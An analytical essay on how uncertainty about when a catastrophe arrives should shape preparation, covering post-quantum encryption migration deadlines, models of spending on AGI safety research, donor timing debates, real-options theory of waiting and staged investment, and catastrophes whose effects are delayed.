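Here x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years the replacement takes, and z is how many years until someone can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will come out too early even if work starts today, because people will keep sending messages under the old encryption until year y, and the last of those must stay secret until year x + y.

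Mosca's inequality treats z, the number of years until a code-breaking quantum computer exists, as known, but it is uncertain. In the Global Risk Institute's 2024 survey, experts gave an average chance of 19% to 34% that one would exist within ten years, depending on how one reads their answers. That is an arrival rate of about 2% to 4% a year.

Governments have mostly chosen deadlines in the 2030s. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre asked organizations in March 2025 to move their most important systems by 2031 and everything else by 2035. That June, the European Union published a roadmap for moving high-risk systems by the end of 2030 and as many others as feasible by 2035. US agencies plan to deprecate RSA formally by 2030, according to CyberScoop.

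If an office finishes in 2035 and its secrets must last ten years, the old encryption must hold until 2045. At arrival rates of 2% to 4% a year, the chance that it fails before then is between 32% and 53%. If the office finishes by the middle of 2027 instead, the chance falls to between 19% and 34%. Faster work can't reduce the risk much further, because most of what remains comes from the ten years of secrecy.

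The inequality shows when an office is late, but working out whether hurrying is worth the cost would take a calculation like the ministry's, with one difference. The ministry's event happens once, so a capability that arrives afterwards is useless. Encryption that someone can break stays broken, so replacing it late still protects every message sent from then on, however high the arrival rate.

### The warnings of December 2026

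The estimates of 2% to 4% a year are about quantum computers, but AI has since become a second threat to the old encryption. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not published the details. Tsai reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had advance word of the findings, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

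On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that those systems already faced a deadline of 1 January under the agency's list of approved algorithms. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone to switch "as soon as possible". But British officials saw "no immediate threat", and a joint statement quoted in EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) also played down any "immediate and widespread threat".

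The warnings and the reassurances can both be right. If the old encryption will hold for another eight years, nobody faces an immediate threat, but an office that must keep secrets for ten years is already late. None of these statements gave a date, so the companies' plans may be better evidence of what they believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved the replacement of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They know more about the weaknesses than almost anyone else, and they chose to shorten the replacement time, which is the only part of Mosca's sum that money can shorten.

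The replacement itself also caused a scare on 30 November, when Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the mathematical problems behind two of the main US post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, found that the best earlier attacks on those standards are already far beyond practical reach and that the new one needs vastly more computation. But the panel expects the new attack to improve. On 3 December NIST (2026), which sets the standards, said it remains confident in them. It urged organizations to speed up the replacement, starting with their riskiest systems, and called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections.

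So it is also uncertain how long the new encryption will stay secure. CIRG recommends choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a broken method quickly. It advises against pausing the switch until the new standards look safer, because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break the old encryption than to carry out the new attack.

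## Spending schedules over many years

So far the ministry has only had to decide whether to buy a single capability. But a lot of preparation, such as research, training and planning, can be paid for a little at a time, so the ministry must decide how much of its money to spend this year and how much to keep. Spending early helps if the event comes soon, but money kept back earns interest, and spreading the work out avoids the waste of doing everything at once.

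### The ministry's fund

Suppose the ministry gives up the capability and puts 100 into a fund that earns 3% a year, which is also the ministry's discount rate. It spends the money on many small projects, each of which permanently reduces the loss a little. Projects in the same year compete for the same few specialists, so spending x in a year buys x^0.3 of preparedness, and doubling a year's spending buys only 1.23 times as much.

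If the ministry moves some money from this year to next, the interest and the discounting cancel out. The only cost of the delay is the chance, h, that the event comes first and the money achieves nothing. Next year's money has to achieve more to make up for that, and it does if the ministry spends less of it, because the first projects each year are the most useful. The gain and the loss balance when yearly spending falls at a rate of h/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43h. The fund then lasts indefinitely if the ministry spends this share of what remains each year:

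share = 3% + 1.43 × h

The 10% expert should therefore want the ministry to spend about 17% of the fund each year, the 3% expert 7%, and the 0.5% expert 4%. The best schedule under the pooled distribution starts at 10%. If the event doesn't happen, the rate falls to 7% of the remaining money after 20 years and 5% after 50.

The table shows what the ministry can expect to achieve at each constant share, as a percentage of the best it could do if it knew the true arrival rate.

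| Share of the fund spent each year | True rate 10% | True rate 3% | True rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 100 | 92 | 76 |
| 10% | 97 | 99 | 89 |
| 7% | 93 | 100 | 95 |
| 4% | 82 | 96 | 100 |

The experts' rates differ by a factor of twenty, but following the wrong one loses at most about a quarter of the benefit. A constant rate of 10% never loses more than 11%. Spreading the money makes the dispute much less damaging than it was for the capability, which the ministry either had or didn't have when the event came.

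### The Cook and Corlouer model

The most detailed attempt to apply this reasoning to AI is by Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. Their funder controls all the money that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, had earmarked for reducing risks from AI. The funder wants to maximise the probability that AGI goes well, for example by not causing a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilisation. The simplest version of the model has four steps:

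1. The fund grows with interest and shrinks with spending: dM/dt = rM − x, where M is the money, r the interest rate and x the yearly spending.
2. Spending adds to a stock of research, R, with diminishing returns: dR/dt = x^η, where η is less than 1.
3. If AGI arrives at time t, the chance of success depends on the research done by then: Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(R − R₀))).
4. The funder's score is the average chance of success, weighted by the probability p(t) that AGI arrives at each time: U = ∫ p(t) Q(t) dt.

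Cook and Corlouer run this version with $4 billion, 10% interest and η = 0.3. Spending $200 million a year for two years then adds 9.8 units of research, while spending $400 million in one year adds 6.0.

The third step is the main difference from the ministry's fund. Q follows an S-shaped curve. When R is far below R₀, success is unlikely and a little more research barely changes that. Near R₀, where the chance is 50%, each extra unit helps a great deal, and far above R₀ more research adds little. The ministry's original capability was an extreme case, because it was useless when half-built.

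The full model has a second stock, influence, which is the funder's ability to get AI developers and governments to act on the research. Research loses 3% a year as it goes out of date. Influence loses 25% a year, so half of it is gone in under three years. Influence also gets more expensive as other groups compete for it. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015 and would eventually buy 2% as much. A formula combines the two stocks into a measure of preparedness, which replaces R in the third step. One setting in the formula controls how easily research can make up for missing influence. The model also discounts by 2% a year for other disasters that could make the work pointless.

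A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest score. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that the search can return a good schedule when a better one exists.

### Results from the 2022 inputs

Cook and Corlouer varied the median arrival date and the difficulty of the problem. AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25% chance of going well in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table gives the optimal share of the fund to spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much higher the funder's score is than with constant spending of 4% a year, split equally between research and influence.

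| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 6–8% (+6%) | 5–9% (+2%) |

There are two ranges because Cook and Corlouer's figures are inconsistent. For a hard problem and a 2050 median, they give 6.5%, 5% and 9% in different places. The choice among them probably matters little for the outcome, since in that case even the best schedule beats a constant 4% by less than 2%.

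"The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work" concluded that the effective altruism movement should spend at least 5% of its capital a year on AI risk, when it was spending at most 3%. The gains from a better schedule are relative, so a 15% gain might raise the chance of success from 20% to 23%, about what the funder would get from starting with a third more money.

These results depend on guesses made in 2022. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about some of his estimates for no more than five minutes. His estimate of the fund turned out to be one of the worst. He started from about $32 billion of wealth in the movement, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt less than three weeks after the paper came out. Without that fortune, the same calculation would have put the movement's yearly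 growth at about 7% instead of 21%.

Cook and Corlouer had tested growth of 5% a year, and the optimal spending rate fell but stayed above what the movement was spending. Losing the money would have mattered more. In their model, starting with half as much lowers the score by 31%, more than most of the timing gains in the table. They did not include the risk that a fund might vanish. That risk is a reason to spend sooner, because money already spent on research can't be lost.

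The dates are also outdated. A 2030 median was eight years away in 2022, so the equivalent today is about 2034, which falls between the AI Futures Project's dates and those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

Cook later ran a simulation that drew almost all the inputs at random from ranges he thought plausible, and looked for the spending rate that did best on average. The best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year. When he allowed the rate to change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% a year before then and 6% after. He used few samples and called the results preliminary. Still, 4% to 6% is far below 35% and close to the table's 4% baseline. The very high rates are right only if AI is coming soon, and a funder who isn't sure of that does better with a more moderate rate.

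### Betting on early or late arrival

With a 2030 median, the optimal spending rate is highest when the problem is hard, but with later medians it is lowest when the problem is hard. The S-shaped curve probably explains most of this. A funder with little time has to spend quickly or not at all. A funder facing a hard problem with decades to go is on the flat bottom of the curve, where a little research achieves almost nothing, so it does better to let its money grow until it can pay for enough research to reach the steep part.

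Cook and Corlouer occasionally found that a funder does best to save for a late arrival it thinks unlikely. For this to hold, success must be very unlikely at first but achievable after a few decades of work, other disasters must be rare, and influence must either stay affordable or not matter much. Their example has a median arrival date of 2030, a discount rate of 0.5% a year and a 0.1% chance of success if AGI arrives immediately. The funder in that example is close to giving up on the early years.

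Spending heavily now, even though AGI will probably come late, makes sense when research can't replace influence and influence quickly decays or becomes expensive. In Cook and Corlouer's example, the median date for AGI is 2050. Influence over an industry is cheapest before others start competing for it, so the funder buys it early even though much of it will have faded by the time it is needed. Cook and Corlouer thought this strategy deserved more study because the opportunity would not last.

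A ministry can make a similar distinction without the model. If specialists will cost about the same in ten years, the ministry can wait to hire them. If it needs an agreement with a foreign supplier before other countries' orders take up the supplier's capacity, waiting could be much more harmful than the ministry would estimate from the arrival rate alone.

### A warning shortly before arrival

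In Cook and Corlouer's main results, the funder gets no warning before AGI. They also tried a version in which an unmistakable warning comes shortly before AGI and the funder can quickly spend part of its savings. Spending 10% of the money over six months raised the score by 36% compared with having no warning, and spending 20% over a year raised it by 56%. The optimal spending rate before the warning also rose, which they hadn't expected.

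Yearly spending is the same in both cases, so the larger gain comes entirely from having twice as long. Extra money does very little in this phase. Cook assumed that doubling last-minute research spending would produce only 3.5% more research, because few people would have the access or skill to do useful work by then.

The percentages themselves are unreliable. The model raises research spending to the power 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 during it, so the comparison between the two depends on the unit of money, which should make no difference. Spending at a rate of $1 billion a year buys 5.6 times as much research before the warning as during it if the funder counts in millions of dollars, and 32 times as much if the funder counts in thousands. The results in the main table don't have this problem, since they assume no warning.

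### What a better forecast is worth

If spending schedules depend on the date, better forecasts of it are valuable. *How important are accurate AI timelines* (Cook, 2022) estimates that value by comparing two funders, one sure of a distribution with a median of 2027 and the other sure of one with a median of 2039. Each then learns that the other was right and switches to the matching schedule.

Cook writes in his summary that learning AI will come early raises the score by 40%, and that learning it will come late raises it by 20%. But in his worked example, learning that AI will come early raises the funder's score by 20%, from 0.178 to 0.213, and learning that it will come late raises it by 35%, from 0.127 to 0.172. The worked example is probably right, because Cook also writes that the gains are greater for people who are very confident of an early date.

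The results for the ministry's fund are nearly the same. If the ministry has followed the 0.5% expert and the 10% expert is right, switching at the start would have raised the expected benefit by 21%. In the opposite case, the gain would have been 32%. The ministry can't recover money it has already spent, but if the event hasn't happened, it can still spend money it has saved for too long.

Cook found almost no gain when a funder's confidence in the early distribution changed by less than ten percentage points, and little when it moved between 40% and 60%. A ministry that already gives its experts roughly equal weight should probably not pay much for a fourth opinion unless that opinion could nearly settle the question.

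### Simpler rules

Michael Dickens, a writer on philanthropy who was deciding how to give away his own money, described a much smaller model in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021). Donors in the model decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, and they invest the rest. They don't know when AGI will come or how much research will be enough. With a median arrival date around 2050, spending peaks at about 3% a year. With a median a century away, donors spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. With a median ten years away, they spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1% to 2% after that.

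These rates are far below Cook and Corlouer's, apparently mainly because the two models value leftover money differently. In Dickens's model, donors who survive the arrival of AGI can spend their remaining capital on other good things, while Cook and Corlouer's funder gets no value from money left at the end. In an earlier draft of Dickens's model, leftover money also had no value, and the donors spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything. The difference in rates therefore depends partly on whether the fund has any other use, as a government's nearly always does, and not only on views about AI.

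In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) sets out a simple rule for his own savings. He would like to give equal amounts every year until AI makes his money irrelevant, because early gifts can compound, late gifts benefit from better information, and he doesn't know which matters more. If AI were five years away, he would give 20% of the original sum each year, and if it were ten years away, 10%. If both are equally likely, he puts half the money into each plan, so he gives 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for another five.

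With a full distribution over dates and a median of seven years, he would give about 20% in the first year under the rule and less each year after. He recommends recalculating every year, because each year that passes without AI arriving is evidence about the date.

Under the rule, the ministry would spend about 13 in the first year and 8.5 in the second, compared with about 10 and 9 under the best schedule. The rule spends more at the start because it sets aside the full budget for every possible date, including this year. The money for this year has to be spent immediately, although it will be useful this year in only 4.5% of cases. But the rule fits on one page, and a finance minister can check it by hand using only the arrival distribution.

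Dickens's analysis ignores investment returns. One reader objected that funds betting on AI might return 50% to 100% a year, which would favour waiting. Dickens answered that he assumes returns of about 5% a year, too low to change the result, and that a few years of very high returns are no evidence that they will continue.

### Quick projects and slow ones

These models treat preparation as a single good that money buys at a given rate. In practice, some projects produce results within months and others take a decade, and the date affects the right mix of projects more than it affects the right total spending.

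Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) made an early case for slow projects. Ord argued that research today on a danger decades away may address the wrong danger, or the wrong part of it, because people see the distant future less clearly. He thought such research could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. Other kinds of work are worth more if done early, including finding out that the whole effort is going in the wrong direction, training people, and recruiting others. An early hour of recruiting, for example, might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence and can't be hurried by adding staff at the end, though Ord was less sure how much that mattered.

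Ord recommended spending about a decade on growth and working out which direction to take, then shifting towards research on specific risks. He relied on a survey in which experts put human-level AI at about 2040. On that schedule, the shift would have begun around 2024. That would have left about three years for the specific research if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, or fourteen years if Ord's current median of 2038 is right.

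Dickens's model gives an even more extreme result when he applies it to people instead of money. If recruiting makes the workforce grow by 20% a year and the median date is 2050, then in the model's optimal schedule everyone recruits until 2050, and only after that does about 30% of each decade's labour go to research. This result comes from assuming a high growth rate with no limit on growth. A field in which nobody had yet done any research would also struggle to train or attract people.

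Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued the other side. If AI comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each extra hour counts for more. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he reasoned, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it, so an extra hour is worth half as much when the total is twice as large. He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at the following 50 years, using median guesses from a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

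value of early work ÷ value of late work = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3

Three numbers determine the value of preparing for early arrival relative to late arrival. The first is how likely early arrival is compared with late arrival. The second allows for our clearer view of what would help in the near future. The third is how many times more work the late problem will eventually receive. Preparing for early arrival came out three times as valuable, even though colleagues thought early arrival less than a quarter as likely.

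That calculation assumes that work today doesn't lead to more work tomorrow. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that it does, with both fields growing exponentially. The ratio then depends on how much work each problem has received so far, and becomes 0.22 × 3, or about 0.7, so late work is about 1.5 times as valuable as early work. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

With the lowest of his colleagues' guesses for every input, early work in the first model is worth an eighth as much as late work, and with the highest it is worth 150 times as much. Ord's current dates make AI roughly as likely to arrive by 2035 as in the 50 years after, which raises the first input from 0.22 in 2015 to about 0.9. Early work is then worth more than late work in both models, unless the other guesses have shifted a lot since 2015.

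Ord has since come closer to this view. In his 2026 article for Forethought, he wants governments to hedge against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared. But he thinks the specialists already working on AI risk may have gone too far in that direction and may undervalue projects that take five years or more.

In Ord's example, a book takes about five years to go from planning to real influence on readers. He gives AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book about existential risk, because he feared that AGI was too close, and he now counts it among the best things he has done. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have its effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives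 first, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

The chance that a five-year project finishes before the event depends on whose forecast is used. It is 80% under Ord's odds, so the project needs to be only 1.25 times as good as an immediate one. It is only 10% at the 46% yearly rate implied by the AI Futures Project's forecast, so the project would have to be ten times as good. The ministry's pooled distribution is close to Ord's, with an 81% chance for a five-year project and 69% for a ten-year one.

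The best mix may also differ between people and money. Taylor and MacAskill (2026), in *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, compare AI research becoming fully automated in 2027, 2035 and 2045. They estimate that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30% to 50% more on average with the 2035 date than with the 2027 date, partly because institutions would have longer to prepare. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is therefore worth more if full automation comes in 2035, and someone who focuses on 2027 needs to achieve a 30% to 50% larger reduction to compensate.

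Taylor and MacAskill think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably do achieve much more by preparing for an early event. They think funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. They call many of their numbers guesses, but the distinction between experts and funders doesn't depend on those numbers, and it would suit most governments. A ministry can assign its existing experts to plan for an early event while its new money pays for training, buildings and research that will take years.

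### When other people are spending too

Cook and Corlouer assume a single funder. This fits many national stockpiles, which one ministry buys, but it fits AI safety poorly. When there are several funders, the best schedule for each depends on what the others do. If the others are spending too fast, a patient funder can do best by saving everything until they run out of money. The others may then spend even faster because they know someone else is saving for later.

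In 2026 this became a practical dispute among donors. MacAskill argued that large donors should invest their money and give most of it away during the "intelligence explosion", a period when AI does AI research and progress speeds up sharply. One reason to wait is that donors could then pay for AI workers, which Taylor and MacAskill expect to be much easier to hire in large numbers than people. In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), from Manifund, a charity that funds AI safety projects, puts the share at 30% to 50%. Spread over three years, the first estimate is less than 2% a year and the second is 10% to 17%.

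Manifund accepts that investments in AI could do very well, but argues that the people who will give to AI safety later are mostly invested in AI already. If AI shares rise sharply, a donor who waits will have more to give, but so will the others, and the best projects will already have funding. Kaufman had made a similar argument in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* in December 2025, when there was talk of Anthropic going public at a valuation of $300 billion. Many of its employees were sympathetic to effective altruism and might soon be rich, so he considered drawing on his savings to give before they did.

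Outside research has a similar effect. Cook and Corlouer's model includes only research that the funder pays for, and they consider this its biggest weakness, especially for late dates. The omission is harmless if universities, companies and governments do little research, but if they do a great deal, the funder's own schedule hardly matters. Cotton-Barratt's factor of ten is a guess at how much more work a late problem will get, most of it from other people. In both his first model and Manifund's argument, a funder should spend now, while help is scarce, because more help is likely later. By the same reasoning, a funder that expected others to lose interest should save.

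These models also assume that a ministry can save, which many governments don't allow. If unspent money returns to the treasury at the end of the year, the ministry can't keep a fund and must spend its allocation each year or lose it. The best schedule for the ministry's fund starts at 10% and falls slowly over decades, but under yearly budgets each of those payments would need a new vote.

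## Waiting, building in stages and acting on warning signs

A ministry that loses its unspent money at the end of each year can still put off a decision until it knows more. Economists have studied this kind of waiting since the 1970s, mostly for dams, mines and factories, and often find that it is worth more than people expect. An event with a disputed date is a harder case, because the ministry may learn nothing while it waits and the event may happen in the meantime.

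### Costs that nobody can recover

The idea came from conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that someone wants to develop before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. Because building would destroy the wilderness permanently, preserving it has an extra value, which is that the government can still allow building later and can use what people learn in the meantime to decide. Claude Henry, a French economist, published the same argument in the same year. The argument doesn't assume that the government dislikes risk, so it applies even to one that cares only about average results.

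Economists now call this extra worth option value, because the right to invest later resembles a financial option to buy a share at a fixed price. The work on calculating it is called real options theory. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates it with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest, building today earns an average profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises earns an average of $386 in today's money, so the firm should wait even though building now would be profitable.

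The $86 difference is the benefit of waiting minus its cost. By waiting, the firm loses a $100 sale but saves $72.70 by paying for the factory a year later, so the delay costs $27.30. In return, the firm avoids a 50% chance of paying $800 for a factory worth $550. Avoiding that loss is worth $113.60 on average in today's money.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, extended the idea to projects whose value keeps changing, so that there is never a day when all the uncertainty ends. One of their examples is a canal through the Everglades, which would damage the park for good. They derived how far the benefits of such a project should exceed its cost before anyone builds it:

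benefits ÷ cost = b ÷ (b − 1), where ½σ²b(b − 1) + gb = r

σ measures how much the project's value swings in a year, g is its expected growth and r is the interest rate. If the value swings by 20% a year, with no expected growth and 4% interest, b is 2 and the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. If it swings by 40%, the investor should wait until the benefits are 3.7 times the cost.

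The usual lesson of the field is that more uncertainty means more delay. In *Preventing Environmental Disasters in Investment under Uncertainty*, Kort, Lavrutich and colleagues (2021) give this as the main conclusion of the standard textbook, by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994). Taken at face value, it would mean the ministry should hold back, since its experts disagree by a factor of twenty.

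### Only bad news counts

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, worked out what the value of waiting depends on. According to Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, one should invest now if and only if

cost of delay > chance that news will show the investment to be a mistake × size of the mistake

Possible good news doesn't matter in this rule. If the high price in Pindyck's example were $1,000 instead of $150, building today would earn an average profit of $4,550 instead of $300, but waiting would still be better by the same $86. A firm that waits gets the high price too, so all it gains by waiting is the chance to avoid the low one. Economists call this the bad news principle.

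Investing in the capability is a mistake only if the event is very unlikely. Any research the ministry pays for while it waits therefore needs to be able to show that the arrival rate is below the break-even rate of 0.9% a year.

Bernanke also pointed out that uncertainty doesn't affect the decision if nobody expects it to shrink soon. If experts have disagreed about the date for twenty years and will probably disagree for another twenty, their disagreement is no reason for the ministry to wait, however wide it is.

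The cost of delay is also larger for preparedness than for a factory. A firm that waits loses a year of sales, whereas a ministry that waits may find that the event has happened and the harm is permanent. Giovanniello and Perroni (2020), in *Climate Change and Pandemics*, put both losses into one formula. Two governments can act today at a cost of 1 each, or wait until they know whether the danger is real and then act at a cost of γ. If the danger is real, acting today is worth v to each of them. Acting later is worth δρv, where δ is the discount factor and ρ is the share of the benefit that survives the delay. Together they do best to act today if they think the chance that the danger is real is above

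1 ÷ (δγ + (1 − δρ)v)

If v is 10, γ is 1, δ is 0.97 and delay removes a fifth of the benefit, two governments that decide together should act once they are 31% sure. If they decide separately, they wait until they are 48% sure, because each counts only the half of the benefit that goes to its own people. When they are between 31% and 48% sure, both wait, although both would be better off if they both acted. In Giovanniello and Perroni's epidemic model, the gap between separate and joint decisions grows with the number of countries.

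### When the unknown is a date

In most of these models, the investor watches a project's value drift up and down. With an arrival date, there may be nothing to watch until the event happens, and then it is too late to prepare.

McDonald and Siegel considered a version of this in which the value of the opportunity can suddenly fall to zero. They found that the yearly chance of this has the same effect as a higher interest rate, so they add it to r in their formula, which weakens the case for waiting. In the example with 20% swings, an investor without this risk waits until the benefits are twice the cost. If the event would end the chance to prepare, the yearly rates of the ministry's three experts, 0.5%, 3% and 10%, lower that multiple to 1.9, 1.7 and 1.5 respectively.

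Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda, in *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events*, studied what happens when people become less sure of the date itself. In their model, a firm can launch a product whose profits will grow until some unknown date, perhaps when a rival appears, and shrink afterwards. If the firm launches just before that date, it never recovers its costs. They proved that when the possible dates are spread more widely around the same average, the firm should launch sooner whenever the wider spread lowers the arrival rate at the moment when it had planned to launch. The usual lesson implies that it should launch later. A wider spread can lower that rate because it puts more probability on very early and very late dates, so a firm that has got past the very early ones may be fairly safe for a while.

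Their numerical example is less reliable than their proof. The average date is two years away in each case, and they report that the best launch time falls from 0.58 years to 0.56 and then 0.2 as the variance of the date rises from 5 to 8 and then 40. Solving their launch condition with the same inputs gives about 0.59, 0.62 and 0.52, so the firm's best wait first lengthens and then shortens. They also report that the widest spread lowers the value of the opportunity, but with the same inputs the value rises throughout. The corrected launch times still support their main point that a wider spread of dates can lead the firm to launch either earlier or later.

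Their event harms the product, while the ministry's event makes the capability useful, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But the ministry's numbers follow a similar pattern. If everyone were sure the rate was 1.2% a year, the average wait would be 81 years, the capability would be worth 57, and a three-year delay would cost about 7. The three experts' waits also average 81 years, but under their forecasts the capability is worth 172, and a three-year delay in which the ministry learned nothing would cost about 50. Disagreement makes delay about seven times as expensive because it makes an early event much more likely.

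The comparison reverses if we hold the average rate fixed instead of the average wait. If everyone were sure that the rate was 4.5% a year, a three-year delay would cost about 63, so disagreement makes waiting slightly cheaper. How greater uncertainty about the date affects the decision therefore depends on what people would have believed if they had agreed.

### The ministry's three plans

Suppose that in year three, whatever the ministry does, new evidence reveals the true rate. It might be a geological record of how often the event happened in the past. The ministry can do nothing until then, commit to both stages today, or build stage one now and decide on stage two when the evidence arrives. The table gives the value of each plan in today's money, at the usual 3% discount rate.

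| Plan | True rate 10% | True rate 3% | True rate 0.5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing until year three, then build if it is worthwhile | 246 | 203 | 0 | 150 |
| Commit to both stages today | 364 | 243 | −91 | 172 |
| Build stage one, then decide | 364 | 243 | −10 | 199 |

Bernanke's rule explains the first two rows. Waiting costs 117 if the 10% expert is right and 40 if the 3% expert is right, but saves 91 if the 0.5% expert is right. Averaged across the three experts, the cost is 52 and the saving is 30, so the ministry should commit today if its only choices are to commit or wait. Waiting would be better if the news were due within about a year and a half.

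Building in stages is better than either because it reduces the possible mistake from 91 to 10 without delaying the capability. Holding back even the first 10 would make sense only if the ministry expected the news within about two months.

Stage one can also be worth building when the whole project would lose on average. If the ministry were 85% sure that the 0.5% expert was right, and split the rest equally between the other two, committing to both stages would lose 32 on average. Building stage one and then deciding whether to build stage two would gain 37. Stage one remains worthwhile until the ministry is about 97% sure that the 0.5% expert is right, while committing to both stages stops being worthwhile at 77%.

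Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, describe a project of this kind as a chain of options, in which each payment buys the right to make the next. They also show that stages don't always help. In their model, nobody learns anything decisive by building or by waiting, and the value of the finished factory keeps drifting. The firm should then be more demanding than usual. With 5 million still to spend, at a rate of at most 1 million a year, it should go on only if the finished factory would be worth at least 9.49 million today. In earlier work that they cite, by Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman, the firm learns something about the project at each stage, and starting can make sense even when the whole project has a negative expected value. So the case for stages depends on what the ministry will learn by the end of stage one.

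Without outside information, the ministry will know very little. Three quiet years shift the weights on the three experts from a third each to 28%, 35% and 37%, and the pooled arrival rate falls only from 4.5% to 4.0%. Stage two still looks like a very good investment, so the ministry builds it in every case. Its plan is then the same as committing today and is worth 172, without the extra 27. If the ministry could learn only from the event's absence, about 50 quiet years would have to pass before it should decide against stage two.

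An imperfect study is worth little too. Suppose a study in year three tests whether the 0.5% expert is right, and gives the correct answer 80% of the time. The ministry should ignore it. Cancelling stage two saves 90 if the 0.5% expert is right but gives up about 414 on average if either of the others is, so the ministry should cancel only if it is more than 82% sure that the 0.5% expert is right. A study result in that expert's favour would make it only about 70% sure. A study that is correct 90% of the time would add about 3 to the value of the plan, compared with 27 for certain knowledge. A ministry that defends a delay by pointing to research under way should be able to say what result would make it cancel, and how likely that result is.

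Being able to add to a project later can also make it easier to start. Kort and colleagues modeled a firm with a polluting project that can pay extra to make accidents less likely. If the firm has to decide on the extra measures at the outset, it delays the project. If it can add them later, it starts sooner and eventually spends more on safety, but the public has less protection in the meantime. Staged preparedness has a similar weakness, because a ministry that has built only the first stage can call itself prepared for years while it has nothing that works.

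Analysts sometimes use the language of options to claim more than the theory supports. Antikarov (2025), in *Valuing the Invisible Shield*, a guide for emergency managers, compares two valuations of a backup communication system that costs $1.2 million to buy and $60,000 a year to maintain for 15 years. The traditional method gives a loss of $1.7 million and the options method a gain of $2.3 million. But the loss is just the total cost, with no benefits counted. His three scenarios add up to a 48% chance each year that the region needs the system, and the smallest benefit he lists is $2 million. Even if each use brought only that benefit, an ordinary calculation would give a gain of about $7 million. The system's benefits are large enough to justify buying it without any option value. The same is true of the ministry's finished capability, whose value already includes the chance that nobody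 ever uses it.

### Events that may already be under way

Some catastrophes can be neither wholly in the future nor in the past, because the cause has happened but the effect has not yet appeared. For example, warming may already have set off the irreversible melting of the Greenland ice sheet, and nobody would know for decades.

Liski and Salanié (2026) modeled this situation in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*. When some quantity, such as the temperature or the number of people infected, passes an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe that happens after a random delay. The planner sees only the catastrophe, not when it was triggered. Liski and Salanié contrast the planner with a skater on thin ice, who may hear the first crack in time to turn back towards the shore.

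Their central quantity is the "legacy of the past", the probability that people have already triggered a catastrophe that hasn't appeared yet. Suppose there was a 40% chance that last year's actions triggered one, and that the delay before it appears averages five years. If nobody takes further risks, the legacy falls to 20% after five quiet years and 8% after ten. If the delay averages 50 years, the legacy is still 35% after ten quiet years. The history therefore matters as well as the present level, because a rapid rise in emissions over the last decade leaves a larger legacy than the same rise a century ago.

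A larger legacy can justify either more caution or less, depending on how much acting now would reduce the damage. If it would help only a little, a planner who thinks the catastrophe is probably coming should enjoy the benefits of the risky activity until it arrives. In one simulation of a pandemic, the planner lets infections rise to 50 on the model's scale if certain that no catastrophe has been triggered, and to 110 if certain that one has. If acting now would reduce the damage a lot, a larger legacy calls for a stricter lockdown at first. As weeks pass without a catastrophe, the planner relaxes the lockdown and infections return to their starting level.

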